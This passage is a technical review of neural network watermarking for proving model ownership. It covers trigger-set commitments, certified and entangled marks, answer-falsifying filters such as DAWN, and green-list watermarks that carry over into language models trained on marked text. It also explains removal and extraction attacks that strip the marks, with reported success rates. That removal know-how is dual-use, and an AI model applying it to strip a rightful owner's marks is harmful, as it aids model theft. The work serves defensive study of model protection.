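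The difficulty is that Verify also checks that the labels are wrong, and somebody has to look at the images to judge that. Adi and colleagues solve this by revealing part of a larger key:

1. The owner commits to 4n images and labels, for example 160 if n is 40.
2. A hash of all the commitments determines which of them the owner must open, on average half. The owner cannot choose the selection directly.
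3. Anyone can check that the opened images have wrong labels.
4. The owner embeds only the unopened images, about 80 in the example.

Each ordinary image that a cheating owner included with its correct label would have a one-in-two chance of being opened. The chance that more than 40 such images all stay hidden is below 2<sup>−40</sup>, so at least about half of the embedded labels are almost certainly wrong. However, the owner could change one commitment and try again until the hash gave a favourable selection. To prevent this, n must be large enough that about 2<sup>n</sup> attempts are infeasible, but a larger n also makes the key longer.

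This kind of public verification requires the suspect model itself, because the proof includes running the model on the secret images. An owner with only black-box access can't produce it. Adi and colleagues also left open how to make the proof efficient enough for practical use.

*ZKROWNN* (2023) presents the first complete system for extracting a neural network's watermark within a zero-knowledge proof. According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), after a one-time setup, the owner can generate a short proof that anyone can check with a public key. Only a few kilobytes of data have to be sent besides the proof. The zero-knowledge proof addresses the loss of secrecy, but the owner still has to obtain the suspect model first.

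### Generating the whole key from one secret

Later schemes have kept parts of this design. Yang and colleagues use KeyGen, Mark and Verify, but their verification key contains the images and labels themselves instead of commitments to them. These three algorithms do not prevent an accuser from making up a key afterwards.

*ChainMarks*, by Choi and colleagues, generates all triggers from one secret seed. The owner hashes the seed to get the last trigger, hashes that to get the one before it, and continues down to trigger 1. In a first dispute, the owner might reveal only triggers 1 to 20. A judge can check that each is the hash of the next, but nobody can calculate trigger 21 without reversing the hash function. The remaining triggers stay secret, so the owner can use them in later disputes instead of needing several keys.

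The trigger labels come from the owner's digital signature, converted into a sequence of class numbers. This leaves an accuser less freedom to choose convenient labels. Watermarking with 100 triggers lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Choi and colleagues calculate that 14 matches out of 100 are enough to prove ownership on CIFAR-10, with a chance of about two in a trillion that a guessed key would do as well. This is far too optimistic because the calculation assumes an average of ten matches with very little variation. If a network puts almost all random inputs into one class, the number of matches is roughly the number of times that class occurs in the signature. A given class occurs at least 14 times in 100 random labels about 12 per cent of the time. For a false-positive rate below one in a million, the owner would need 28 matches.

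Poursiami and colleagues applied the approach of Adi and colleagues to hyperdimensional classifiers, generating 50 artificial inputs and their random labels from a secret key. The owner can commit to the whole set by timestamping a hash of that key, instead of making two commitments per trigger.

The experiments covered three kinds of classifier, with triggers making up about 1 per cent of the training examples. The two that learn by correcting their mistakes gave at least 47 of the 50 expected answers on average, and marking lowered their accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points. The third adds up the vectors of all examples in a class, so the ordinary examples outweighed the triggers. It gave only 3 to 8 expected answers, about as many as chance would produce.

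Poursiami and colleagues also tested what happens when a thief trains a second key into a marked model. The conventional neural networks they included for comparison still gave 49 or 50 of the owner's expected answers on average, but they also gave 19 to 32 of the thief's. Both keys passed the test on all four datasets, so a judge would have to decide between them by the dates of the commitments.

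## Removal tests on leaked copies

The date of a commitment helps an owner only if the watermark is still in the leaked copy. A thief who has the parameters can change any of them and use ordinary images to check that the model still works.

### What counts as a successful removal

An attack removes a mark if it meets three conditions:

- Mark: the copy's share of expected answers falls below the threshold for a match.
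- Accuracy: the copy loses no more than a set amount of accuracy.
- Cost: the attack takes much less data and computing time than training an equally good model from scratch.

Without the last two conditions, no mark could survive, because a thief could fill the model with random numbers or train a new one.

Whether a watermark counts as surviving removal can depend on the threshold. Yang and colleagues reset the last layer of a watermarked CIFAR-100 network and then retrained the whole network. The copy still gave 56.7 per cent of the expected answers, so the watermark survived under their 20 per cent threshold. It would have failed the Verify rule of Adi and colleagues, which tolerates about 26 per cent mismatches on CIFAR-100.

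The accuracy limit matters just as much. Qiu and colleagues attacked frontier stitching on CIFAR-10 with FeatureRE, after which the network gave only 32 per cent of the expected answers, well below the threshold of 53.3 per cent that Lukas and colleagues measured for this scheme. But the network's accuracy fell from 92.8 to 81.0 per cent, so the attack failed under a limit of five percentage points. Overall accuracy can also hide damage. An ImageNet model that no longer recognises one of its 1,000 classes loses only about 0.1 percentage points, so Lukas and colleagues recommend measuring each class separately.

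They record the cost of each attack but set no limit on it, because they expect a determined thief to pay. Training their ImageNet network took about 100 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost $43. One effective removal attack took 23 hours and cost about $10, or 23 per cent of the training cost. The argument for setting no limit is weaker for large models. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of $4.6 million for training the language model GPT-3. An attack costing the same share of that would cost over $1 million.

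Studies also differ in how much data they give the attacker. For attacks that modify the model, Lukas and colleagues provide a third of the training images, mostly without the true labels. They reason that someone with plenty of labelled data would train a model instead of stealing one. Bansal and colleagues give the attacker as many labelled images as the owner has, and allow half as many training passes through them as the owner made. Surviving this attack shows that a mark is very robust, though one that fails may still be good enough against a thief with less data.

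### Eleven schemes under the same rules

Designers of early watermarks usually tested them against a few attacks they chose themselves. Shafieinejad and colleagues (2019) challenged the resulting claims in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-Based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack, mentioned earlier, penalises large weights and then fine-tunes the copy to recover accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had difficulty reproducing a complete removal. Lukas and colleagues found that the attack removed Adi and colleagues' mark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but often only weakened other marks. Lee and colleagues (2021) published another early evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. Qiu and colleagues cite it and the work of Lukas and colleagues as evidence that black-box marks cannot withstand the range of known attacks.

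Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes, eight of which an owner can check through an API. They surveyed 29 attack methods and let both sides choose their settings from a list. The attacker chose the settings that removed the mark with the least loss of accuracy. The owner chose those that left the attacker worst off, so a scheme could not fail merely because it was badly configured.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Result |
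|---|---|---|
| Input processing | Alters each image before the model classifies it, for example by blurring or compressing it | Usually weakened marks without removing them |
| Model modification | Changes the parameters, for example by fine-tuning or pruning | Removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet |
| Model extraction | Trains another model on the marked model's answers | Removed almost every mark on both datasets |

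No scheme withstood all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for an "entangled" watermark by Jia and colleagues and by at most two for the others. The entangled scheme trains the model to represent triggers and ordinary images by the same internal features, so that removing the watermark also damages accuracy on ordinary images. It would have counted as robust on ImageNet if the limit on accuracy loss had been two points instead of five.

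Frontier stitching failed on both datasets, though often under different attacks. The attacks that defeated other schemes also differed between datasets, so robustness on one dataset is poor evidence of robustness on another. Marks in ImageNet models were generally harder to remove, perhaps because the attacks did more damage to a model with a more difficult task.

On CIFAR-10, one attack removed all eleven marks, so a thief would not need to know which scheme the owner used. The attack takes a network trained for another task and fine-tunes it on the marked model's answers. On ImageNet, no single attack removed every mark, but this one did when combined with label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers.

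The lenient 5 per cent threshold makes this result more convincing, because a stricter test would require more matches and make every mark easier to remove. But their attacker has an advantage over a real thief, who cannot use the owner's key to compare the results of different settings.

### Fine-tuning and revival

Marks can also fade without any attack, because legitimate customers fine-tune models on their own data. Ngo and colleagues studied this in 2025 with five schemes on CIFAR-10:

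- the scheme of Adi and colleagues
- ROWBACK, which uses adversarial examples as triggers and spreads the mark across the network's layers
- the certified watermark of Bansal and colleagues
- the entangled watermark
- APP, introduced in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), which looks for small parameter changes that would damage the mark and trains the model to withstand them

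They embedded 200 triggers in a ResNet-18 and, for three of the schemes, in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The owner trained on 70 per cent of the remaining images, and the attacker fine-tuned on the other 30 per cent. For ResNet-18, training and fine-tuning each made 50 passes through their data, so fine-tuning took about 43 per cent as much training as the original model. Under the computation condition above, that is a lot of computation for an attack.

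All five watermarks weakened, and none was consistently better than the others across different triggers, labels and learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). APP's developers had reported that it beat other methods by more than 30 per cent on every network they tried. In the comparison by Ngo and colleagues, it held up well in the vision transformer at a low learning rate but had no general advantage.

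Watermarks usually lasted longer if all triggers had the same label. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network needs less capacity to learn one unusual answer than several. Robustness therefore conflicts with effectiveness, because an independent model that puts all strange images into one class could match the whole key.

Ngo and colleagues found that training fine-tuned networks again on the owner's original data, without any triggers, sometimes completely restored a mark that had faded. This worked best when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate and the triggers had nothing in common with the training images. Marks that used images with text written over them as triggers recovered least. The mark probably returned because fine-tuning had moved the parameters only a short way from the marked solution, and training on the original data moved them back.

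An owner could use this as evidence, but somebody would have to retrain the suspect model. That requires either a service that lets customers fine-tune the model or a neutral party with access to the parameters. The argument also assumes that unmarked models do not improve in the same way. This is plausible for random labels but doubtful for frontier stitching, because its expected answers are correct and more training on good data may help any model get them right.

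Some marks barely weaken under ordinary adaptation. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a mark for models that control robots based on images and instructions. Its developers tested two changes that were not attempts to remove the mark. Detection confidence stayed close to 100 per cent when they adapted a marked model to a different set of tasks, and again when they reduced its camera views from two to one.

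### Approximate triggers

Fine-tuning weakens a mark without targeting it. In other attacks, the attacker looks for inputs that activate the mark. Suppose an owner trains a model to answer "aeroplane" whenever an image contains a certain small coloured patch. Because neural networks generalise, the model will also answer "aeroplane" for many similar patches. The more of these patches there are, the easier it is for an attacker to find one. The attacker can then train the leaked copy to ignore that patch. The copy will probably ignore the owner's patch too, because both patches work through much the same internal features.

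These similar patches are the approximate keys that Qiu and colleagues try to eliminate. They measure how specific a mark is by adding random noise to the trigger until the model is no more likely to give the owner's label than some other label. The score is the standard deviation of the noise at that point, and a lower score means a more specific mark.

The SEW method creates approximate keys for training by adding noise to the trigger. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the noisy triggers were so similar to the real one that the model gave the owner's label for only 53 per cent of the key. With a standard deviation of 1, they were too different to make the mark much more specific. SEW therefore adjusts the noise during training, which lengthens training by only about 1.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the marked network had an accuracy of 92.79 per cent, against 93.16 per cent for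 an unmarked one.

Qiu and colleagues tested three attacks that reconstruct triggers and make the model forget them. Dehydra was built for watermarks, while MOTH and FeatureRE come from research on harmful backdoors. The table gives the percentage of expected answers that remained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Mark | Noise tolerated (lower is more specific) | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
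|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch without SEW | 0.357 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Patch with SEW | 0.036 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| Frontier stitching | 0.224 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 32.0 |
| Adi and colleagues | 0.066 | 14.7 | 76.3 | 97.0 |
| ISSBA, with a different trigger for each image | 0.037 | 4.3 | 79.0 | 85.7 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for SEW, because the trigger is the same and only the training differs. All three attacks erased the mark without SEW, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points, but left it almost intact when SEW was used. Results on CIFAR-100 and on a smaller version of ImageNet were similar.

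The other rows show that specificity alone does not explain robustness. ISSBA is almost exactly as specific as SEW by this measure, yet Dehydra removed it. Qiu and colleagues also calculate that SEW reduces the space of possible approximate keys by a factor of about 10<sup>108</sup>. The patch has 6 × 6 pixels with three colour values each, or 108 numbers, and the tolerated noise falls roughly tenfold in each. But attackers use the model's gradients to guide their search instead of searching at random, so the size of the space is a poor predictor of how long the search takes.

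Dehydra removed the frontier stitching mark on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, although an older trigger-reconstruction attack had failed to remove it on either dataset in earlier tests by Lukas and colleagues. After Dehydra, the model got only 9 per cent of the key right. This is oddly low, since an unmarked model should get about half of a frontier stitching key right. If the key follows the original design, the attack left its own trace in the form of unusually many mismatches, which a test that looks only for unusually few would miss.

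Fine-tuning and pruning weakened SEW only after badly damaging the network's accuracy. A thief's server can also add noise to every image it receives, which can weaken a mark that responds only to exact triggers. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the marked network gave only 15 per cent of the expected answers, but its accuracy also fell from 93.0 to 62.6 per cent, so this is not a successful removal.

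SEW has withstood six attacks selected by its own developers, while every earlier scheme failed when tested against a much larger set. The developers left out attacks that train a new model on the marked model's answers, arguing that anyone with enough data to do this could train a model independently.

### Certified watermarks

Each test of this kind covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. Bansal and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every change to the parameters up to a certain size. They measure size by the Euclidean distance. If an attacker changes the parameters by δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

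‖δ‖ = √(δ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + δ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …).

The check itself involves random noise:

1. The judge makes many copies of the suspect model and adds noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of each copy.
2. The judge sends the key to each copy and records its share of expected answers.
3. The median of these shares is the result of the check.

A thief who moves the parameters by a distance ε also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but only by ε/σ standard deviations. The old and new clouds still overlap, which limits how far the median can fall. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then for every change smaller than ε,

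median after the attack ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile before the attack.

For ε = σ = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If 84 per cent of the noisy copies gave at least 51 per cent of the expected answers before the attack, the median copy still gives at least 51 per cent afterwards, whatever the thief did within distance ε. To get a useful guarantee, the owner trains the model to recognise the triggers despite the noise.

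The next table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger images have text written over them. The last column is the lowest accuracy that Bansal and colleagues found when they searched for the most harmful change within each distance.

| Distance | Guaranteed share of expected answers | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 76.2% |
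| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |

At a distance of 1.8, the lowest accuracy was 8.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a guarantee beyond 1.8 would be meaningless and that theirs is substantial in comparison. But this limit applies only to the most harmful direction, and a thief, who chooses directions that preserve accuracy, can go much further.

Fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 network's weights beyond the guaranteed distance of 1 during the first pass through the data. They moved 2.85 at a low learning rate and 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. At a steady pace, they would exceed the guaranteed distance after about a third of a pass at the low rate and a twentieth at the high rate. These distances involve tiny changes to individual weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a distance of 1 corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003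 per parameter, and a distance of 20 to 0.006.

More noise during training extends the guarantee but reduces accuracy. Raising σ from 1 to 1.2 increases the guaranteed share at distance 1 from 51 to 98 per cent but lowers the network's accuracy from 86.0 to 84.2 per cent. Even with σ = 1, the marked network was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than one without the watermark, and training took about twice as much computing.

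Later work has extended the guarantee to other measures of how much the parameters change. An attacker might change every parameter by a small amount, which adds up to a large Euclidean distance in a large network. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, use a different kind of smoothing, whose guaranteed radius does not shrink as the number of parameters grows. *Cert-LAS* (2026) applies certified watermarks to text-to-image models. Its experiments show why testing with random changes is not enough. For one existing mark, random changes had to reach a magnitude of 0.009 before detection noticeably suffered, but changes chosen to harm the mark needed only 0.0003. All these guarantees still hold only up to a fixed distance, and a thief can make larger changes. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking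 to Fine-tuning* (2025) reviews such results and finds no earlier watermark with a theoretical guarantee against fine-tuning itself.

An owner who has only an API cannot use the certified check at all, because it requires adding noise to the suspect's parameters. In their 2024 work on capacity, Li and colleagues accordingly list certified verification as inapplicable to black-box access. The owner can still send the triggers to the suspect model as usual, without any guarantee. Bansal and colleagues compared both checks with an ordinary watermark after 50 passes of each attack on CIFAR-10:

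| Attack | Ordinary mark, through an API | Certified mark, through an API | Certified mark, with parameter access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate | 17.2% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 14.1% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Further training on the marked model's own labels | 29.7% | 81.3% | 100% |
| The same with a penalty on large weights | 8% | 27% | 0% |

A check with parameter access still detected the mark after fine-tuning far beyond the guaranteed distance. When queried through the API, the same networks gave the expected answers about as often as random guessing among ten classes would, and slightly less often than networks with the ordinary mark. Training with noise did help when the attacker had no true labels and continued training the copy on the marked model's answers. Adding the penalty on large weights defeated even the check with parameter access.

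## Copies trained on the model's answers

Le Merrer and colleagues note that their scheme and similar ones assume a leaked copy of the model. They call it crucial to find marks that also survive extraction, in which a copier trains a new model on a service's answers.

The copier can query the service with photographs from the web or with generated images. Each query gives the copier more information if the service returns a probability for every label rather than only a label.

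### Why an ordinary key disappears

The copier does not know the key and has no reason to send any of its inputs, so the odd answers never enter the copy's training data. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. As a mark, the owner also makes it answer 1 whenever x<sub>2</sub> is −1, which never happens in normal use. The network answers 1 if this score is above zero:

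x<sub>1</sub> + 2 max(x<sub>2</sub>, 0) − max(x<sub>2</sub> + 2, 0) + 1.

For ordinary inputs, the score simplifies to x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1, as it should. For x<sub>2</sub> = −1 it equals x<sub>1</sub>, so the network answers 1. A copier who queries only ordinary inputs ends up with the score

0.96x<sub>1</sub> + 1.08 max(x<sub>2</sub>, 0) − 1.

The copy is nearly as good as the original model on ordinary inputs. When x<sub>2</sub> = −1, however, its score is never above −0.04, so it answers 0 and does not carry the watermark.

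When Jia and colleagues watermarked a small digit classifier in the usual way, the key images activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. The watermark uses capacity that the network doesn't need for its main task, so it does little harm to accuracy, but a copy trained on the model's answers can learn the task without learning the watermark.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, measured the loss of the watermark on CIFAR-10 with a key of 100 ordinary images given random wrong labels. The marked network gave all 100 expected labels and the extracted copy gave none, although the copy was nearly as accurate (90.6 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for the marked network). The copy had fewer matches than the ten or so expected from random guessing because it had learned to classify such images correctly.

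### Marking the answers

If a copier won't query the inputs in the owner's key, the owner can build a key from the queries the copier does send. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) uses a filter in front of the service to give wrong answers to a small, secretly chosen share of queries. Those queries and their wrong answers form the key, and a copy trained on them learns the watermark.

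For each query, the filter computes a 256-bit code from the input and a secret key, using a cryptographic hash function. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and falsifies the answer if the number is below r × 2<sup>128</sup>, where r is the share of answers to change. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the probabilities of the most likely classes. The same input therefore always gets the same answer, so several accounts cannot expose the false answers by comparing the answers they receive. The owner records the falsified queries for each customer, so a match also indicates whose queries went into the copy.

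The share r depends on how much evidence the owner wants. Szyller and colleagues assume a million customers and allow a probability of at most 2<sup>−64</sup> of a false match with any of their keys. Each test must then have a false-positive rate below 10<sup>−6</sup> × 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−26</sup>. With ten classes and mismatches allowed on half of the key, the key needs 109 inputs to reach that rate. If a copier needs 100,000 queries to build a useful CIFAR-10 copy, the filter has to falsify 0.109 per cent of answers.

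The next table gives results for copies of three large classifiers. The copier trained each copy on a classifier's answers to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, then used another 100,000 to make a copy of that copy. "Key" is the percentage of answers that matched the expected ones.

| Task | Answers falsified | Owner's accuracy | Copy: accuracy | Copy: key | Copy of the copy: accuracy | Copy of the copy: key |
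|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 0.047% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.109% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 100% | 84.9% | 11.9% |
| Caltech-256, 256 classes | 0.027% | 74.6% | 72.0% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 9.7% |

The mark entered all three copies. Elsewhere the paper gives 72.5 per cent for the traffic-sign copy, which is still enough to pass. Copying the first copy removed the mark, because the first copy has no filter and gives wrong answers only to the images it memorised. The copier queries it with different images, so the key disappears just as an ordinary one does. Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN does not protect against copiers with unlimited natural images. Copiers who had to rely mostly on synthetic images did much worse, and their second copy of a digit classifier was right only 49 per cent of the time.

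The 17.6 per cent that remained in the traffic-sign model may still be useful evidence. It amounts to eight or nine matches on a key of about 50, where random guessing among 43 signs would give about one. That many matches is hard to explain by chance if the owner already suspects one particular customer, but a few keys will match that well by accident if the owner tests those of a million customers.

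A copier can also weaken the mark during training. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off neurons to reduce memorisation, cut the share of expected answers in a small CIFAR-10 copy from 92 to 25 per cent, while the copy's best accuracy fell only from 79 to 77 per cent. But Szyller and colleagues argue that the copier needs spare labelled images to know when to stop, because accuracy fluctuated widely during such training.

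Lukas and colleagues designed another attack specifically for DAWN. The copier sends several slightly different versions of each image and averages the answers, so one false answer among them has little effect. *DynaMarks* (2022) lists the same weakness. To counter this attack, DAWN can compute the code from the model's internal representation of the image, which should be the same for all versions. In a test on MNIST, it was the same in at least 85 per cent of cases when the changes were small, but the main experiments did not use this defence.

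DAWN reduces accuracy only slightly on average, but it does so by deliberately giving wrong answers, including to honest customers. At the CIFAR-10 setting, it falsifies about 1,090 of every million answers, and the customer cannot tell which. The owner must falsify a larger share of answers to identify colluding accounts, because each holds only part of the key. For 35 such accounts on Caltech-256, the share would be almost 1 per cent. DAWN does not watermark the owner's model, so it cannot help identify a leaked copy.

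*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) applied the idea to language models by falsifying 0.1 per cent of answers on two tasks. The method worked only against copiers who did not expect it, because others could evade it by extracting the model again with different queries or by using differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example.

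### Sharing features with ordinary inputs

Jia and colleagues instead try to make the watermark inseparable from the model's normal task. For example, the owner might add a small square to images of the digit 1 and train the model to classify them as 9s. With ordinary training, the model would learn the square as a separate exception. Jia and colleagues want the model to represent the altered 1s with the same internal features as real 9s, so that a copy trained to recognise 9s also learns the watermark.

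They measure the overlap with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Let d be the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs, and let T be a number that sets how quickly the influence of distant inputs fades. For each of N inputs, A<sub>i</sub> is the sum of e<sup>−d²/T</sup> over all the other inputs, and S<sub>i</sub> is the same sum over those in its own group, either altered 1s or real 9s. Then

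SNNL = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log(S<sub>i</sub>/A<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose T is 1 and an altered 1 has just two neighbours, another altered 1 at d² = 1 and a real 9 at d² = 9. Its term in the sum is about 0.0003. If the real 9 moves to d² = 1 as well, the term rises to 0.69. A high value therefore means the groups overlap. During training, the owner rewards overlap by multiplying this value by a weight κ, summing over the layers, and subtracting the result from the usual loss.

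Jia and colleagues assumed a strong copier who has the owner's training inputs and knows the structure of the network. The table gives the percentage of expected answers in the copies, minus the rate for unmarked models. The last column compares the accuracy of models with entangled and ordinary marks.

| Data and network | Ordinary mark in the copy | Entangled mark in the copy | Accuracy lost by entangling (points) |
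|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 65.7 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.0 | 58.1 | 0.2 |
| Spoken words | 3.6 | 41.7 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 5.7 | 24.6 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 18.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

The mark is much weaker on the harder image tasks. On CIFAR-10, even the owner's model scored only 25.7 per cent. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership of any of these copies with 95 per cent confidence. They use random guessing as a cautious estimate for unmarked models.

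That estimate can be too low, because every key input has the same expected label. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Class-feature Watermark* that unmarked CIFAR-10 networks gave the expected answer to 17.5 per cent of an entangled key, rather than 10 per cent. An owner who assumes 10 per cent would accept 16 matches out of 100 as proof at the 5 per cent level, but an unmarked network that matches 17.5 per cent of the time reaches 16 in about 70 per cent of tests.

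### Widening the margin

Kim and colleagues start from the geometry of the decision boundary. When a model learns a wrong label for one image, it usually creates a tiny region with that label around the image. A copier's queries are unlikely to land there, so the copy's boundary leaves the region out. A larger region is more likely to affect the answers that the copier sees.

To enlarge the region, the owner trains the model to give the chosen label y′ to the key image x and to every slightly altered version of it. The loss for the key is

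L<sub>key</sub> = average over the key of max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(x + δ, y′),

where ℓ is the usual loss and δ is a change of at most ε per colour value. In each round, the owner searches for the change that does most to break the mark, and trains the model to withstand it. Kim and colleagues used five search steps and an ε of 5/255, about 2 per cent of the range from dark to bright. The key images ended up at most 0.023 from the boundary on a scale from 0 to 1. In the copies the distance was 0.008 to 0.009, so extraction transferred part of the margin.

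Kim and colleagues tested the margin-based mark on three kinds of copies of a CIFAR-10 model, all made with the owner's training images. Copies trained on the model's probabilities gave 82 per cent of the expected answers, and copies trained only on its labels gave 51 per cent. Copies that also used the true labels gave 73 per cent, compared with only 1.6 per cent for the entangled mark in the same test. When the copier used a different type of network, the figure for the margin-based mark fell to 32 per cent, still far above the zero matches found for unmarked models.

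The method lowers the model's accuracy. The marked CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for the one with an ordinary key. The copies had accuracies of 91.2 to 93.1 per cent, so the copier ended up with a more accurate model than the owner's.

### Conflicting results and a later attack

Later tests of these two marks gave widely different results. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained copies on the full CIFAR-10 training set, while Xiao and colleagues allowed 25,000 queries and used extraction methods that select their queries.

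| Expected answers in CIFAR-10 copies | Entangled | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 18.7% | – |
| Kim and colleagues, copier sees probabilities | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40.8% | 78.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.3–99.7% | 10.0% |

*MEA-Defender* (2024) reports a success rate of only 3.37 per cent for the entangled mark, against 83.53 per cent for its own. The ranking of the two marks in the table depends on who ran the test, so the success rate in any one paper is weak evidence of what would happen with a real copier. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of queries and how they were chosen. Training settings also matter. The margin-based model that Xiao and colleagues tested was only 73.8 per cent accurate, which they attribute mainly to a conflict between the method and data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted or flipped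 versions of each image.

Someone who copies a model also has the copy's parameters and can try to remove the watermark by changing them. Most removal methods work poorly against the shared features of entangled marks, so Xiao and colleagues designed an attack that does not need to find them. The attacker takes a small set of ordinary images, alters them strongly with the fast gradient sign method and gives them random labels. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on these images together with unaltered ones. This scrambles the model's answers to inputs near ordinary images, where key inputs are likely to be. The attack also pushes the last layer away from its original weights.

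Xiao and colleagues tested the removal attack on the marked model, but a copier could also use it on an extracted copy. With 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data, the attack lowered the share of expected answers for the entangled mark by about 91 percentage points and accuracy by 0.54 points. Removing the margin-based mark even raised accuracy, from 73.8 to 82.5 per cent, because the fine-tuning reintroduced data augmentation.

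Xiao and colleagues' own alternative uses unaltered images. The owner collects images from several classes outside the model's task and trains the model to put them all into one class. Unmarked models should spread these images across classes. Verification measures the clustering by counting answers that give either the expected label or a second label that the images tend to move to after an attack. On CIFAR-10, copies scored 75 to 79 per cent on this measure after extraction and the new removal attack, compared with 12 per cent for unmarked models. That result covers no removal attacks other than the one Xiao and colleagues designed. Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points on four of the five tasks.

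### Marked models can be easier to fool

The drawbacks described so far are losses of accuracy on ordinary test data, but Zhu and colleagues found one that such tests miss. They took models for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for a single pattern that would make a model misclassify as many images as possible. The pattern could cover at most 200 pixels, less than half a per cent of each image.

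| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.3% | 2.4% |
| Certified mark of Bansal and colleagues | 97.2% | 71.0% |
| Entangled mark | 95.9% | 83.2% |
| *MEA-Defender* | 87.9% | 67.1% |
| Margin-based mark | 89.8% | 12.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues' mark | 98.0% | 2.5% |

The certified mark lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, which most papers would describe as harmless. But the attack succeeds about 29 times as often. Learning the mark teaches the model to link a small pattern to a wrong label. Ordinary test images don't contain the pattern, so this link doesn't affect the accuracy score. An attacker doesn't need the owner's exact pattern, because similar ones also work. For a model that reads traffic signs or screens uploads, this vulnerability could matter more than a point of accuracy.

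The margin-based mark looks much safer, partly because its training resembles adversarial training, which makes models harder to fool. But when Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained both a marked and an unmarked model, the marked one was still less robust.

They also built a deliberately crude mark to show how misleading overall accuracy can be. They relabeled unaltered images of one class as another and repeated them very often during training. The mark survives extraction almost perfectly, because the copier's queries include images of that class and receive the wrong label. In the extreme case, the model gets the whole class wrong, but on CIFAR-100 this lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. A mark can therefore score well on both survival and overall accuracy even though the model mislabels customers' images of one class.

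Their alternative, like frontier stitching, uses a key whose expected answers are correct. They use an image generator to create difficult but recognisable images, and train the owner's model to classify them correctly. To avoid accusing competitors whose models are simply good, they also use a control set of similar images that the marked model gets wrong. The score is the accuracy on the key minus the accuracy on the control set. A strong competing model should do well on both and so score close to zero. Unmarked models scored between −1 and 0.2 per cent, while extracted copies scored 88 per cent on CIFAR-10, 83 on CIFAR-100 and 68 on Imagenette.

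### Language models trained on watermarked text

Someone who copies a language model trains a new model, the student, on the original's text, which the owner may already be watermarking. If so, traces of the watermark can appear in the student's writing. Researchers call this radioactivity. It works much like DAWN, except that the mark is a slight bias across many words instead of a few wrong answers.

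A student trained on enough text with a green-list watermark learns to prefer the same green tokens after a given previous token. The owner can ask the student for new text and count the green tokens. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance and the student produces 52 per cent. In 1,000 tokens, that is an excess of 20, which chance could easily explain because the typical variation is about 16. In 10,000 tokens, the excess is 200 and the typical variation is 50. An excess that large would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 tests. The owner has to count each repeated phrase only once, because repetition can look like a bias.

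The watermark leaves a stronger trace in the student model if marked text makes up much of the training data and the same word sequences recur often enough for the student to learn the watermark's preference. Paraphrasing the text, mixing in other sources, and further training weaken the trace.

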